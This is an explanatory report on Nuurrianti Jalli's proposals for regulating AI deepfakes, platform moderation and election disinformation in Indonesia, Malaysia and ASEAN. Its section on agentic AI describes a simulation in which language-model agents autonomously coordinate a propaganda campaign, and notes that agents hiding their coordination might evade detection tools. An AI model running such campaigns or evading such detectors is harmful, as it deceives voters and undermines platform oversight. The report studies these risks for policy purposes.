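# Nuurrianti Jalli's regulatory recommendations on AI-generated election disinformation

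## Indonesia's 2024 election and the case for labelling AI-made political content

Nuurrianti Jalli is a media scholar who studies disinformation in Southeast Asia. Jalli's contributor page on Fulcrum, the commentary site of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, lists positions as an associate professor at Sunway University in Malaysia and a research affiliate of the Data and Democracy Research Hub at Monash University Indonesia. Jalli was formerly a visiting fellow at ISEAS. Jalli published the recommendations on AI and elections, some alone and many with co-authors, largely as short policy commentaries on Fulcrum and at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), also in Singapore.

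Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive others, while misinformation is spread without that intent. Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. The broader term "synthetic political content" covers any campaign or other political material made or altered with AI, whether or not it is deceptive. A label marks the content itself as AI-made, while disclosure is a campaign's duty to declare that it used AI.

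### The AI content of the campaign

Prabowo Subianto, the defence minister and a former general accused of human rights abuses, won Indonesia's presidential election of 14 February 2024 by a landslide over Anies Baswedan and Ganjar Pranowo. Jalli and Maria Monica Wihardja, an ISEAS fellow who co-coordinates the institute's programme on media, technology and society, based their proposals on how AI was used in that campaign (*Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Fulcrum, 2024).

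One viral deepfake showed Prabowo giving a speech in Arabic. *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024) traces the video to a real speech he gave in Indonesian at the Ministry of Defence in November 2023. Indonesia has the world's largest Muslim population, and Jalli told The Conversation (2024) that voters think fluent Arabic reflects well on a Muslim leader, so even a crude fake can improve a candidate's image. A second deepfake, in which the voice of Nasdem party chairman Surya Paloh scolded Anies, hurt the candidate's image by making him look like Paloh's puppet.

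A third video showed former president Suharto, who died in 2008, urging citizens to support his old party, Golkar. Jalli and Wihardja think its makers probably meant to convey a message rather than to deceive viewers. This is plausible, since most Indonesian adults could be expected to know he was dead.

The campaign's best-known AI images were obviously artificial. Prabowo's team presented the former general as a chubby-cheeked cartoon, a style Indonesians call *gemoy*, roughly "cuddly". The team made the figure with the image generator Midjourney, as Duffy (2024) notes in *AI in Context*, although Midjourney's terms forbade use in political campaigns. In Fulcrum's *How TikTok's Visual Politics Shaped Indonesia's 2024 Election*, Jalli, Ika Ningtyas Unggraini and Yearry Panji Setianto describe how the campaign used AI visuals, choreographed videos, memes and viral trends to reach younger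 voters on TikTok.

Prabowo's digital team, PRIDE, also ran a website and app where supporters could generate pictures of themselves posing with the candidates. Users first had to provide personal information. Jalli and Wihardja worry that a campaign could use such data for micro-targeting, which means sending different political messages to small groups or individual voters. They do not report that PRIDE did this.

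The fact-checking organisation Mafindo counted 2,119 hoaxes in the first half of 2024, 31.6 per cent of them election-related, against 2,330 hoaxes in all of 2023, according to Okezone's *Hoaks Semakin Canggih di Era AI, Partai Perindo Dorong Deteksi Dini* (2026). These counts don't separate AI-made hoaxes from other kinds, so they don't show what share of the campaign's falsehoods came from AI.

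### Who believed the deepfakes

Jalli and Wihardja's article is based on a survey by ISEAS and the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia (LSI). Interviewers met 2,020 eligible voters face to face in 34 provinces, in two waves, from 17 to 27 November 2023, just before the official campaign, and from 2 to 9 February 2024, near its end. They reached 1,919 of them both times. The pollsters drew the sample at random in several stages, starting from villages, and matched it to the population by gender, age, religion, province and urban-rural split.

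In the second wave, interviewers played the Arabic speech and the Paloh audio to every respondent, then asked whether they had come across each clip before and whether they believed the event had really happened. Of the respondents, 18.6 per cent had already seen the Arabic speech and 28.2 per cent believed it, while 23.2 per cent had already come across the Paloh audio and 17.6 per cent believed it. Jalli and Wihardja add that 14.5 per cent thought the Suharto speech was authentic.

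Belief in the Arabic speech can exceed exposure to it because the believers include people who first encountered the clip in the interview. At most 18.6 per cent of respondents could have seen the speech during the campaign and believed it by early February, and the true share must be smaller unless everyone who saw it believed it. Muhtadi and Wihardja cite a hoax notice about the clip that the communications ministry issued on 9 November 2023, nearly three months before the second wave. More than a quarter of respondents still believed the speech, though nobody knows how many had heard of the notice.

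Jalli and Wihardja also write that 60 to 75 per cent of respondents "could identify" the deepfakes, which is a stronger claim than the questionnaire supports. The possible answers were "yes, it did happen", "doubtful" and "don't know", and 60.4 per cent chose "doubtful" for the Arabic speech and 68.4 per cent for the Paloh audio. A person may doubt a clip without having recognised it as fake, especially when a pollster has just asked whether it is real. Muhtadi and Wihardja do not report showing respondents a genuine clip for comparison, so skill at detection cannot be separated from general suspicion.

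Partisanship shaped belief, but less consistently than the Fulcrum article suggests. In November, Muhtadi and Wihardja asked respondents to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for each pair of candidates. They then estimated how those scores predicted exposure and belief in February, holding age, gender, income, education and religion constant. The more likely people said they were to vote for Anies, the lower their odds of believing the Paloh audio, a result that is statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level. Supporters of Anies and Ganjar also tended to disbelieve the Arabic speech, but that result is significant only at the 85 per cent level. Prabowo's supporters were neither more nor less likely than others to believe the speech.

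A second run of the model used voting intentions from February. In this version, Prabowo's supporters were more likely to have seen both clips and more likely to believe the Arabic one, with all the findings significant at 95 per cent. But intention and belief come from the same interview, so either may have influenced the other. Using the November scores was meant to avoid this problem, and it does for the Paloh audio, which went viral in January. It works less well for the Arabic speech, because the ministry's notice shows that the clip was already circulating before the first interviews.

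The survey supports one fairly solid claim, that Anies's supporters resisted a fake that hurt him, and several tentative ones. It cannot show that any deepfake changed a vote, because the interviews ended five days before polling and recorded intentions rather than ballots, and nobody randomly assigned which voters saw the clips during the campaign. Jalli and Wihardja also call the effect on votes uncertain.

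It is also worth setting the deepfakes beside older material. Muhtadi and Wihardja tested several narratives that had nothing to do with AI, such as the charge that nepotism had influenced the Constitutional Court ruling that let Prabowo's running mate, the president's son, stand for office. Some 48 per cent had heard it and 31 per cent believed it, more than for either deepfake, and the partisan split in belief was clearer. (They class this charge as propaganda, which in their usage need not be false.)

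*Disinformation and Election Propaganda* (Wihardja, Muhtadi and Lee, 2025), a longer study from the same project, found that exposure alone to conspicuous propaganda narratives did not necessarily sway a candidate's committed supporters. Among swing voters, a shift in votes was associated with a change in belief in these narratives, and a change in exposure was not enough. Television and conversation with friends and family were among the top sources of election news, and WhatsApp ranked second in every demographic group. Voters aged 15 to 24 ranked TikTok first as a news source but tenth of fifteen for trust.

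If belief matters more than exposure, as the finding on swing voters suggests, labelling is a sensible approach for regulators because it leaves content online and is meant to change what people make of it. But the narratives associated with shifting votes were claims about candidates, some of them arguably true, and most could be made without AI, so an "AI-generated" label would not have applied to them.

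### Labels and their limits

Jalli and Wihardja put transparency first among their proposals. They want mandatory labels on all AI-generated political content and advertisements, so that voters can make informed decisions, and they want social media companies to be held accountable for their part in spreading it. Their article, a commentary of a few pages, does not specify who must attach the label, how much AI editing triggers the requirement, what counts as political, or who punishes violations, though these details largely determine what a label can do.

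Experiments give some reason for caution about labels. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message on a public policy. They told some participants that an AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinion by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far the message persuaded people, how accurate they thought it was or whether they would share it.

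That experiment used policy arguments, which can be sound whoever wrote them. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested deepfakes of people confessing to wrongdoing. Many participants still used the confession to judge guilt after a warning that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning. One would expect a label to work better on a fake confession than on an argument, because a confession that never happened is not evidence of guilt. Neither experiment took place in an Indonesian election, and a label from a trusted local source might work better or worse, but together they make it hard to assume that voters who read a label will discount the content.

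Labels can also change how people see content without them. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this the implied truth effect. When they attached warnings to some false headlines, participants rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than they otherwise would have. They studied fact-check warnings, not AI labels, so the size of the effect may differ. The effect is still a concern for a mandatory scheme, because a registered campaign with a reputation and a legal address will mostly comply, but whoever makes another recording like the Paloh audio will not. Voters who have learned to expect a label on AI content may then take its absence as a sign that the recording is real.

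WhatsApp makes labelling less effective. A platform can label a public post, but a voter who screen-records the clip and forwards it to a family group may easily lose the label, and friends and family are among the sources Indonesians trust most.

Nobody took the chubby-cheeked cartoon of Prabowo for a photograph, so voters could already see what a label would have disclosed. Jalli and Wihardja object that the cartoon turned an intimidating ex-general with a tainted record into a Gen-Z icon, but they concede that the effect of such images is harder to judge than that of a deepfake. A human illustrator could have drawn the same figure. Duffy asks whether a cartoon of a candidate is a problem at all, notes that many would say no, and doubts that people will agree on where to draw the line or how much disclosure matters.

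The case for labelling the cartoon is therefore weak if the aim is to prevent deception. It is somewhat stronger if the aim is a public record, because journalists and rivals would learn from the campaign's disclosure which tools it used and how widely. Neither a label nor disclosure would remind a first-time voter of Prabowo's past, which is a job for opponents and the press. The risk from the supporters' image app comes from the personal data users gave up. Rules on data would address that risk whether or not the images were labelled.

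Labels look most useful for the Suharto video. Its makers apparently had no need to deceive, so they would lose little by labelling it, and a plain notice could correct the mistake that about one viewer in seven made.

### Regulating the supply chain

Jalli and Wihardja's second proposal goes some way towards meeting these objections. They want rules for the whole information supply chain: the "seeders" who create content, the "spreaders" who pass it on, and its impact on the voters who receive it. They argue that governments should act further upstream, with tighter guidelines on deploying generative AI that could speed the spread of disinformation. (A third proposal, access for researchers to platform data, belongs with the accountability of platforms.)

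The Indonesian campaign shows why an upstream rule is attractive and why it is hard to apply. AI companies already had their own rules. Besides Midjourney's ban, OpenAI had announced in January 2024 that it did not allow people to build applications for political campaigning. Duffy, citing Reuters, describes an Indonesian consultant who built an app on OpenAI's models and sold its services to 700 legislative candidates. The app combined demographic data with material from social media and news sites to generate speeches, slogans and posts for a given constituency. The consultant said the app supported candidates' decisions and did not create campaigns. OpenAI said an initial review had found no evidence that its tools were used in the election.

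A law could do better than these voluntary bans in some respects. It could require the consultant to register the service or the candidate to declare it, and neither duty depends on what OpenAI can see from abroad. A law would still have to separate "decision support" from "campaigning", and there is no clear line between them. The further a rule extends from developers towards people who share content, the more ordinary people it covers. A spreader may be a paid operator with a hundred accounts or an aunt who believed the clip. Disinformation and misinformation differ in intent, and Jalli and Wihardja do not say whether both kinds of spreader should face the same duties. A workable law would probably put duties on developers, campaigns and paid distributors, and exempt people who share a clip because they believe it.

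### Indonesia's rules, then and now

Indonesia had little that resembled either proposal in February 2024. Two days after the vote, Karryl Sagun-Trajano and Jalli (2024), writing in RSIS's *AI and Elections*, criticised the General Elections Commission (KPU) for a "hands-off stance" on AI in campaigning that left voters to tell real content from fake by themselves. They were more reserved about the communications ministry's new circular on AI ethics, listing it among the countermeasures whose effectiveness other countries should watch.

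Their own recommendations were broad. They asked for detection tools that draw on local information sources, though they warned that these tools can fail when a clip's meaning depends on context. They also called for public education in AI, and for AI policies, developed with academics, industry, the media and the public, that protect elections and leave room for electoral reform. They did not recommend mandatory labelling, which came later that year in Jalli's article with Wihardja.

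The first binding change came on 2 January 2025, when Indonesia's Constitutional Court ruled on a petition by Gugum Ridho Putra, an advocate who had sued as a voter. The 2017 election law defines campaigning partly in terms of a candidate's "self-image". According to the court's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025), the judges held that where this phrase concerns photos or images, they must be original, recent and not "excessively edited/manipulated" with AI. They reasoned that voters have a constitutional right to truthful information and that doctored portraits can lead people to vote against their true preferences.

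The ruling goes further than a label, because it forbids the altered portrait instead of marking it. It is also much narrower than what Jalli and Wihardja want, because it covers only how election participants present themselves, and the judges did not extend it to voices, though the petitioner had asked them to. The Paloh audio would fall outside it on both counts. The Arabic speech probably would too, at least to the extent that the voice was what was faked. As a fallback, the petitioner had also asked for a clearly readable statement on campaign material made with AI, which is close to the labelling proposal. The Court declined, saying that this would mean writing a new norm and that lawmakers could consider it when they revised the election law.

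It is unclear whether this ruling bars candidates from using the cartoon. Read literally, it does, because a *gemoy* Prabowo is neither original nor free of heavy AI manipulation. But the Court was concerned with images that mislead voters about how a candidate really looks, and a cartoon does not do that. The ruling also sets no threshold for "excessively", so election officials will have to set one.

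In January 2026 the communications ministry was drafting a regulation requiring AI platforms to label or watermark generated content, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Drafting Rule To Mandate Labels For AI-Generated Content* (2026). Content that failed to comply would be taken down. Kuniawan (2026), in *Indonesia's proposed AI labeling rules move toward binding enforcement*, described draft obligations for platforms, developers and content creators, which would cover much of the chain from seeder to spreader. The draft rules closely resemble Jalli and Wihardja's proposals, though nothing indicates that the ministry drew on them.

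The ministry's draft rule applies to AI content in general, not only to political content. Officials would not have to decide what is political, but voters would see the same mark on a holiday picture and on a forged speech, and might stop noticing it. The rule is also meant to complement two presidential regulations on AI. The one on the national AI roadmap and AI ethics was not yet law when the ministry announced on 27 July 2026 that the government had finished drafting it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting* (2026).

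Election officials have moved more slowly. *Transformation of Electoral Campaigns*, an article in the KPU's journal, lists limited regulation among the problems with AI in Indonesian campaigns. Wisesa (2026) reported in *Pemilu 2029 Rawan Deepfake, Bawaslu Bekali Jajaran Pengawasan AI* that Bawaslu, the agency that supervises elections, has begun training its staff on deepfakes ahead of the 2029 vote, and that its commissioner Lolly Suhenty argued that supervision needs clear rules. On 30 November 2026, Bawaslu launched the method for its next election vulnerability index, which takes AI and the wider digital environment into account, according to Habibie (2026) in *Bukan Sekadar Medsos, Bawaslu Bidik AI dan Ekosistem Digital untuk Pemilu 2029*.

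The rules for 2029 now depend largely on parliament. In October 2026 the house committee responsible for elections named a 23-member working group to prepare a new election bill (CNN Indonesia, *Komisi II Tetapkan 23 Anggota Panja RUU Pemilu, Ini Daftarnya*, 2026). AI is one of ten strategic issues on the group's list, and the group aims to finish a draft by the end of December, according to *Panja RUU Pemilu Bahas 10 Isu Strategis, Termasuk Penggunaan AI* (Anugrahadi, 2026). The committee aims to complete the revision by March 2027 (Utama, *Komisi II DPR*, 2026). Lawmakers can now take up the two requests that the Constitutional Court left to them, a rule for AI-altered voices and a readable statement that a campaign has used AI.

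## Holding social media companies to account, in each country and through ASEAN

A labelling law depends on platforms to carry it out, and Jalli doubts that they will unless governments make them. This doubt comes from research on TikTok during Malaysia's general election of 19 November 2022 (GE15).

### TikTok in Malaysia's 2022 election

In *Disinformation and hate speech*, Jalli (2024) searched TikTok for trending hashtags and keywords, collected 2,789 videos from 1 November to 15 December 2022, and analysed 679 videos with more than 1,000 views. Of these, 373 contained hate speech, including 264 with ethnoreligious hate speech against non-Malays, particularly people of Chinese descent. Malay ultranationalists used the hashtag #13mei, which refers to the deadly riots between Malays and Chinese in Kuala Lumpur on 13 May 1969. After the election produced a hung parliament, some videos suggested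 that the riots could recur if a coalition that included the Chinese-majority Democratic Action Party (DAP) took power.

The study shows that hateful election videos with a real audience were easy to find. Because Jalli chose the search terms and left out videos with few viewers, it does not show that 55 per cent of all election videos on TikTok were hateful. View counts also don't show how many views came from TikTok's ranking system promoting the videos and how many from users looking for them. Jalli does not report that AI made any of the videos, so the study is evidence about content moderation (a platform's decisions to remove, limit or label posts) rather than about AI.

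Jalli wrote in The Conversation (2023) that Malaysian authorities had contacted TikTok about the #13mei videos and that TikTok's automated system had blocked thousands. Others were still online on 15 March 2023, nearly four months after the vote. One accused the DAP of sympathy with communism. It was in standard Malay, so it can't have stayed up because of an obscure dialect, but a moderator may have seen it and judged it an ordinary political smear.

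### Why self-regulation fails, and how good the evidence is

In *Holding Social Media Companies Accountable for Enabling Hate and Disinformation* (2024), a paper for ISEAS, Jalli argues that platforms would lose money if they moderated properly, and that voluntary promises cannot change this. Platforms earn their money from advertising, so they build ranking systems that keep people scrolling. These systems show inflammatory and false posts to more people because such posts hold attention well. Political parties spend heavily on ads at election time, which gives platforms a reason to let misleading ones through. Moderation in smaller languages is also expensive.

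Jalli supports the point about attention with an MIT study in which Twitter users were 70 per cent more likely to retweet false stories than true ones, and with a study of Facebook during the 2020 US election in which false news drew six times as much engagement. These figures show that people respond to falsehood, but not how much the ranking systems added to that response.

The point about advertising money does not apply well to TikTok, which bans political ads yet did worst in a test that Jalli cites. Before the 2022 US midterms, the campaign group Global Witness and New York University's Cybersecurity for Democracy team submitted ten English and ten Spanish ads to each of three platforms. Some ads gave the wrong election date and others told people to vote twice. The researchers deleted the ads before they could run.

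Jalli writes that TikTok failed to catch 90 per cent of the ads while YouTube and Facebook blocked most of them. This matches the figures in Cybersecurity for Democracy's *TikTok and Facebook fail to detect election disinformation in the U.S.*, but the researchers judged Facebook much more harshly than Jalli's sentence implies. YouTube approved none of the 20 ads, whereas Facebook approved five in a first round and, two days later, seven in a second, including half of the Spanish ads.

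Jalli doesn't mention that Facebook and YouTube each approved every false ad in similar tests in Brazil that year, the result that would have helped the argument most. Facebook also approved all the hate-speech ads that Global Witness tested in Myanmar. If YouTube can stop every such ad in the United States, its failure to stop any in Brazil is probably due to a lack of effort, not of technology.

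The platforms' ranking has varied between tests. When the same researchers submitted 20 ads with death threats against US election workers, Facebook accepted 15, while TikTok and YouTube suspended the accounts, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *We're going to kill you all*. In a 2024 US test, TikTok approved four of eight false ads and Facebook only one, Newsday reported. TikTok and YouTube rejected every ad in a British test that year, and Global Witness (2024) asked why standards differed so much between countries. Meta, Facebook's owner, objected that such samples are tiny. That is a fair complaint about tests of eight or 20 ads, which are weak evidence about which company is worst, though they are good evidence that enforcement is uneven.

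### Five remedies

Jalli proposes substantial fines for repeated failures to enforce content policies, but also writes of penalties "each time" a platform lets hate speech or disinformation spread. If a company is fined for every bad post it misses but not for wrongly deleting lawful posts, it will delete whenever it is in doubt. Fining only a pattern of failure creates less of this pressure, but the regulator first needs a way to measure the pattern.

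Regular audits by independent third parties could provide the measurement. The auditors would assess moderation and ad approval and publish their findings. The 2022 ad test was a small audit of this kind, run by outsiders without the platforms' consent. Audits required by law could submit identical ads in Malay, Tamil or Javanese to every platform several times a year, in large enough numbers to answer Meta's objection. Jalli does not say who would appoint or pay the auditors, and a ministry that chose them could influence the results.

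Jalli also proposes making platforms spend a fixed percentage of revenue on moderators who know local languages and cultures, but does not name the percentage or say whether it applies to global or national revenue. If it applies to national revenue, a share of what Facebook earns in a poor country would pay for few moderators in the languages Jalli is most worried about. The rule would also set a level of spending without requiring results, so it would work best alongside audits.

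Jalli is more cautious about liability, writing that lawmakers "may need" to reconsider platforms' legal protection for what users post if someone can demonstrate that algorithms systematically amplify hate and disinformation. Such a change would make a platform liable for promoting a false video but not for hosting one. Systematic amplification would be difficult to prove because each company holds nearly all the evidence about its own ranking system.

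Liability therefore depends on access to data. The ISEAS paper asks only for more transparency about "algorithms and data practices", but Jalli and Wihardja's 2024 article on Indonesia asks platforms to open their data to researchers. With records of what TikTok recommended, and to whom, Jalli's GE15 study could have tested whether the platform amplified the #13mei videos. Such access would require privacy safeguards. Cybersecurity for Democracy asks for a public library of all ads showing the buyer, the spending and the audience. This would be easier to grant and would expose advertisers rather than ordinary users.

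### Malaysia's licences

Malaysia's government has since taken on some of these powers, and Jalli is uneasy about how it may use them. In July 2024 it announced that social media and messaging services with at least eight million users in Malaysia would need a licence. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), which regulates online content, would enforce the rule from January 2025.

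In *Fortifying the Ballot* (2024), Jalli and Khairy Jamaluddin, a former Malaysian health minister, welcomed the plan as a step towards accountability. They supported it on the condition that moderation rules target specific harms already defined in law, and that platforms publish their policies and explain each removal or suspension.

As evidence that platforms can act quickly, they point to Meta's restoration in August 2024 of posts by Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim about the killing of a Hamas leader. Meta restored the posts after the communications minister and members of Anwar's office met its representatives. The episode does show speed, but it also shows how much influence a government already has over a platform when its own posts are at stake, and a licence adds to that influence.

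By 2025 Jalli was more critical. In Fulcrum's *Will Malaysia's New Social Media Licence Shield Users or Curb Freedom?*, Jalli objected that changes to the communications law let officials search and seize without a warrant and demand user data without judicial oversight. The maximum fine for one content offence rose from RM50,000 to RM1 million. Jalli warned that terms as vague as "grossly offensive" may lead platforms to delete criticism of the government to be safe. Jalli still called platform accountability necessary, and asked for clear definitions, transparent enforcement and a role for independent oversight bodies.

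This criticism also applies to Jalli's own July 2024 paper, which called for heavy fines without defining the hate speech or disinformation that would trigger them. The Global Network Initiative, which campaigns for free expression and privacy online, raised a more basic objection in its *GNI Letter to the Prime Minister of Malaysia on Recent Digital Regulations*. It said that a licence binds companies to a communications law that Malaysian authorities have already used against satire and political art. If that is right, drafting the licence carefully will not be enough, and the law itself has to change.

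Companies were slow to comply. By Jalli's account, WeChat, TikTok and Telegram obtained licences, Google questioned whether the rules covered YouTube, and X said it had fewer than eight million Malaysian users. Since 1 January 2026 the government has treated every service above the threshold as licensed, without requiring an application, fee or annual renewal (Malay Mail, 2026). The communications minister named Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube, Telegram and TikTok as licence holders, but not X, according to The Star's *Major social media, messaging platforms now deemed licensed in Malaysia* (2026).

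A large platform can no longer avoid the duties by not applying for a licence. But because the licence is automatic, the MCMC has no chance to check beforehand whether a company has enough Malay-speaking moderators. The commission still relies heavily on requests to remove individual posts. It asked for 47,412 cyberbullying posts to be removed between January and late October 2026, 81 per cent of them on TikTok, according to The Star's *Over 47,000 cyberbullying posts flagged by MCMC in 2027* (2026), whose headline misprints the year. This count is a poor measure of how well TikTok moderates, because it depends on where officials looked and how many people use each service.

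### The suspension of TikTok Live

Indonesia shows that a government may not need to order a platform to restrict its service. On 31 August 2025, TikTok switched off livestreaming across the country for four days. Protests had spread after a police vehicle killed Affan Kurniawan, a 21-year-old ride-hailing driver. TikTok called the decision voluntary, and a senior official said there had been "no order from us", according to Tempo's *Indonesian Ministry Addresses TikTok's Limited Live Streaming Feature* (2025). An interviewee in Global Voices' *Indonesia and the politics of platform governance* (2026) gave a different but compatible account, in which the ministry met platforms privately and they disabled live features afterwards.

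Indonesian rules from 2020 let the state fine or deregister platforms that do not remove flagged content within hours, and companies have learned to act before they are told to. Jalli calls this "anticipatory compliance" in *When TikTok Live Went Dead in Indonesia* (Fulcrum, 2025). Without TikTok Live, journalists and citizens lost a way to document the protests as they happened, and small traders lost income. Jalli argues that the delay in information also left room for rumours.

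Jalli wants governments to stop treating livestream bans as a default response to unrest, and platforms to keep channels open for verified reporting in a crisis. Jalli also recommends that platforms publish more detailed reports on government takedown requests, so that the public can see which ones are political. These reports would help with ordinary removals but might have missed this case, because they would show nothing if officials only hinted at what they wanted. A duty to log all contact between ministries and platforms during a crisis would be more likely to capture such hints.

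A month later the ministry suspended TikTok's registration because the company would not hand over full livestream and monetisation data in an online gambling probe, according to *TikTok registration suspended in Indonesia over refusal to share livestream data* (Kuniawan, 2025). Data access for the state is thus well ahead of the access for researchers that Jalli and Wihardja want, and the two affect users very differently.

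Other specialists share the ambivalence. Sombatpoonsiri's *Tackling the Disinformation Ecosystem* reports a 2025 survey of 100 experts on Southeast Asian disinformation, in which 88 per cent agreed that the lack of oversight on platforms was most damaging and 89 per cent were wary of government-led regulation. The project chose respondents for their expertise, so the figures do not represent public opinion. The results still support some of Jalli's remedies more than others. Audits, ad libraries and access for researchers let outsiders see what platforms do without giving ministers more power over what people may post. Fines and licences do give ministers that power, so they are safe only where courts and regulators are independent.

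### Rules for AI agents

In 2026 Jalli and Wihardja turned to agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks, such as running social media accounts, with little human supervision. They concede in Fulcrum's *Agentic AI on Social Media Platforms in Southeast Asia* that evidence of agent-run propaganda in the region is limited, and they rely mainly on a simulation from the University of Southern California.

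Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, built an imitation of Twitter with 50 AI agents. Ten were operators told to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed, with profiles drawn from real American Twitter users. In one setting, the operators knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In a third, they periodically proposed tactics, which a separate agent merged into a shared plan. The researchers ran each setting three times.

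Operators coordinated heavily even when they knew only their goal, with 82 per cent of their re-shares going to one another. Knowing their teammates raised that share to 96 per cent, about as much as group planning did (94 per cent). Ordinary agents re-shared the average operator post 0.75 times when operators knew only their goal and 1.19 times when operators planned as a group. But the operators' audience did not become more diverse, and the number of comments per post barely changed.

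Jalli and Wihardja conclude that agents can carry out information warfare against an election with minimal or no human involvement. The simulation supports the narrower claim that agents can organise the work of a campaign once a human has set the goal. The "voters" were also language models, and adopting a hashtag does not show a change of opinion. Ballon, in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, adds that a larger run with 500 agents gave consistent results, which addresses concerns about the simulation's size but not its other limitations.

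They propose that regulators require tests of how groups of agents behave together in high-stakes settings such as elections. The USC simulation suggests why testing agents one at a time is insufficient, since such tests cannot reveal how agents amplify one another. A company such as Meta, which is testing AI assistants for its platforms, could run a similar experiment before releasing them, but a propagandist running agents privately would skip it.

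They also want platforms to update the tools that detect coordinated accounts. Meta's framework for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" targets networks of fake accounts, and Jalli and Wihardja think adaptive agents will weaken it. In the simulation, however, operators re-shared the same posts far more often than ordinary agents did, and their own posts were much more alike, so the group stood out even where a single post did not. Ballon reports that the researchers recommend looking for these patterns. But the operators were instructed to promote content, not to conceal their coordination, and agents told to hide might be harder to catch.

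The other difficulty is false alarms, because a detector that flags coordination will also flag real people acting together. Sombatpoonsiri describes homemakers and party volunteers in Indonesia who joined anti-Rohingya campaigns partly from conviction, and Thai fans of an opposition politician who synchronised their posts so the algorithm would promote them. A platform would need further evidence that no human is behind an account before acting on a flag.

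Jalli and Wihardja want users to have a "right to know" when they are dealing with an AI. Like labeling, this right depends on detection, because covert operators will not comply. Jalli and Wihardja therefore add that civil society groups need the technical capacity to identify agents themselves, and to probe AI systems for failures in local languages.

They cite Brazil as a model of cooperation. Its Superior Electoral Court has had agreements with major platforms since 2018 to speed up responses to election content. It helps that the partner is a court rather than a communications ministry. Yet Facebook and YouTube approved every false ad in the Brazilian tests in 2022, four years after the agreements began. The tests measured ad review, not how fast platforms respond to the court, so they do not show that the agreements failed. They do suggest that a country copying the agreements will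 still need audits.

### What ASEAN can add

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued a voluntary *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in 2024. It recommends that organisations that develop or deploy AI follow principles such as transparency, fairness, security and accountability, and decide how much human involvement each use requires. A 2025 expansion on generative AI, also voluntary, covers deepfakes and disinformation and recommends measures such as tracing where content came from and reporting incidents.

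Jalli and Wihardja object that nobody can enforce such guidance. Jalli and Jamaluddin add that a regional text cannot fit each country's culture and politics, and they want Malaysia to write its own AI rules. Vietnam already has its own. Jalli and Wihardja say that in December 2025 it became the first country in the region to enact a binding AI law, effective from March 2026, but that the drafters had generative AI in mind, not agents.

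Under national laws, each small country has to deal with very large companies alone, so Jalli's 2024 paper also asked ASEAN members to develop shared standards and regulations for content moderation. Jalli expected consensus to be hard and suggested starting where governments already agree, on online exploitation, the protection of minors and violent extremism. Those areas do not include election disinformation, and governments that compete in elections or do not hold free ones have little reason to agree on what counts as a political lie.

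There is a good case for keeping regional rules non-binding. ASEAN works by consensus and non-interference, so a binding code would need the consent of governments that already restrict speech heavily. Jalli's article on TikTok Live mentions Thailand's takedown orders under its royal-insult law and Cambodia's blocking of Facebook and news sites during elections. A binding standard acceptable to every member government might well be worse for voters than none. Members also differ in capacity, and a voluntary scheme lets the better-equipped states start first. Jalli and Wihardja cite an index of AI readiness in which Singapore ranks 7th of 195 countries and Myanmar 173rd. A proposal published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, would likewise adapt ASEAN's existing soft-law instruments to AI agents, but it warns that others can exploit states with weak monitoring.

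ASEAN could bargain strongly with platforms even if its own rules are not binding. Sombatpoonsiri points out that platforms depend on Southeast Asia's large markets, and thinks ASEAN should use this to press for transparency in algorithms and moderation. Members could jointly demand an ad library or independent audits without first agreeing on which posts are false.

Jalli's proposals have moved in this practical direction. In their 2026 article, she and Wihardja accept that ASEAN is unlikely to adopt binding AI provisions like the EU's anytime soon. They propose a regional network for reporting incidents, a common taxonomy of agentic AI risks, and shared protocols for evaluating systems across borders. The taxonomy has to come first, because reports are of little use if one country counts a network of automated accounts as an incident and another counts a student protest as one. With common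 definitions, election officials in Malaysia could learn about a set of accounts recently active in Thailand before those accounts reached Malaysian voters.

The proposal does not specify who could file or read reports. If only governments can, their political interests would influence the reporting network, and it would exclude the researchers and fact-checkers who often find these campaigns. ASEAN leaders agreed in October 2025 to set up a regional AI safety network, which could be a good place for such reports if it admits people from outside government.

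## Fact-checking and media literacy in Malaysia

Platforms and election officials can act on a false claim only after someone has established that it is false, and few organisations in Malaysia check political claims. To address this, Jalli and Jamaluddin recommend an independent fact-checking body, AI tools designed for Malaysian languages, and media literacy lessons for all ages.

### The gap in political fact-checking

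Malaysia's leading fact-checking services are Sebenarnya.my, which the MCMC runs, and MyCheck, which belongs to Bernama, the national news agency. When Jalli and Jamaluddin contacted them, both said they do not check political content. MyCheck may be less strict in practice, since Digital Watch's *Fact-checking journalism evolves in Malaysia* lists government policies and politics among the topics of MyCheck's 164 reports. Both accounts could be true if those reports covered things like forged government notices rather than politicians' own statements.

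Smaller projects mostly appear for general elections and then stop. The most substantial of these is JomCheck, an alliance of academics, media outlets and civil society groups founded in 2022. It relies on grants and has struggled to attract attention on social media. During GE15 it received just over 120 tips from the public, according to UKM's *JomCheck to Combat the Spread of Disinformation During State Elections*.

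Jalli and Jamaluddin are worried that UKM, the National University of Malaysia, is one of JomCheck's main founders. A disciplinary rule bars public university staff from making statements that could embarrass the government or damage its reputation, so an academic who debunks a minister's claim risks breaking it. Jalli and Jamaluddin cite no case of JomCheck holding back because of the rule. But self-censorship rarely leaves a record, and staff have a good reason to avoid checking the most contentious claims.

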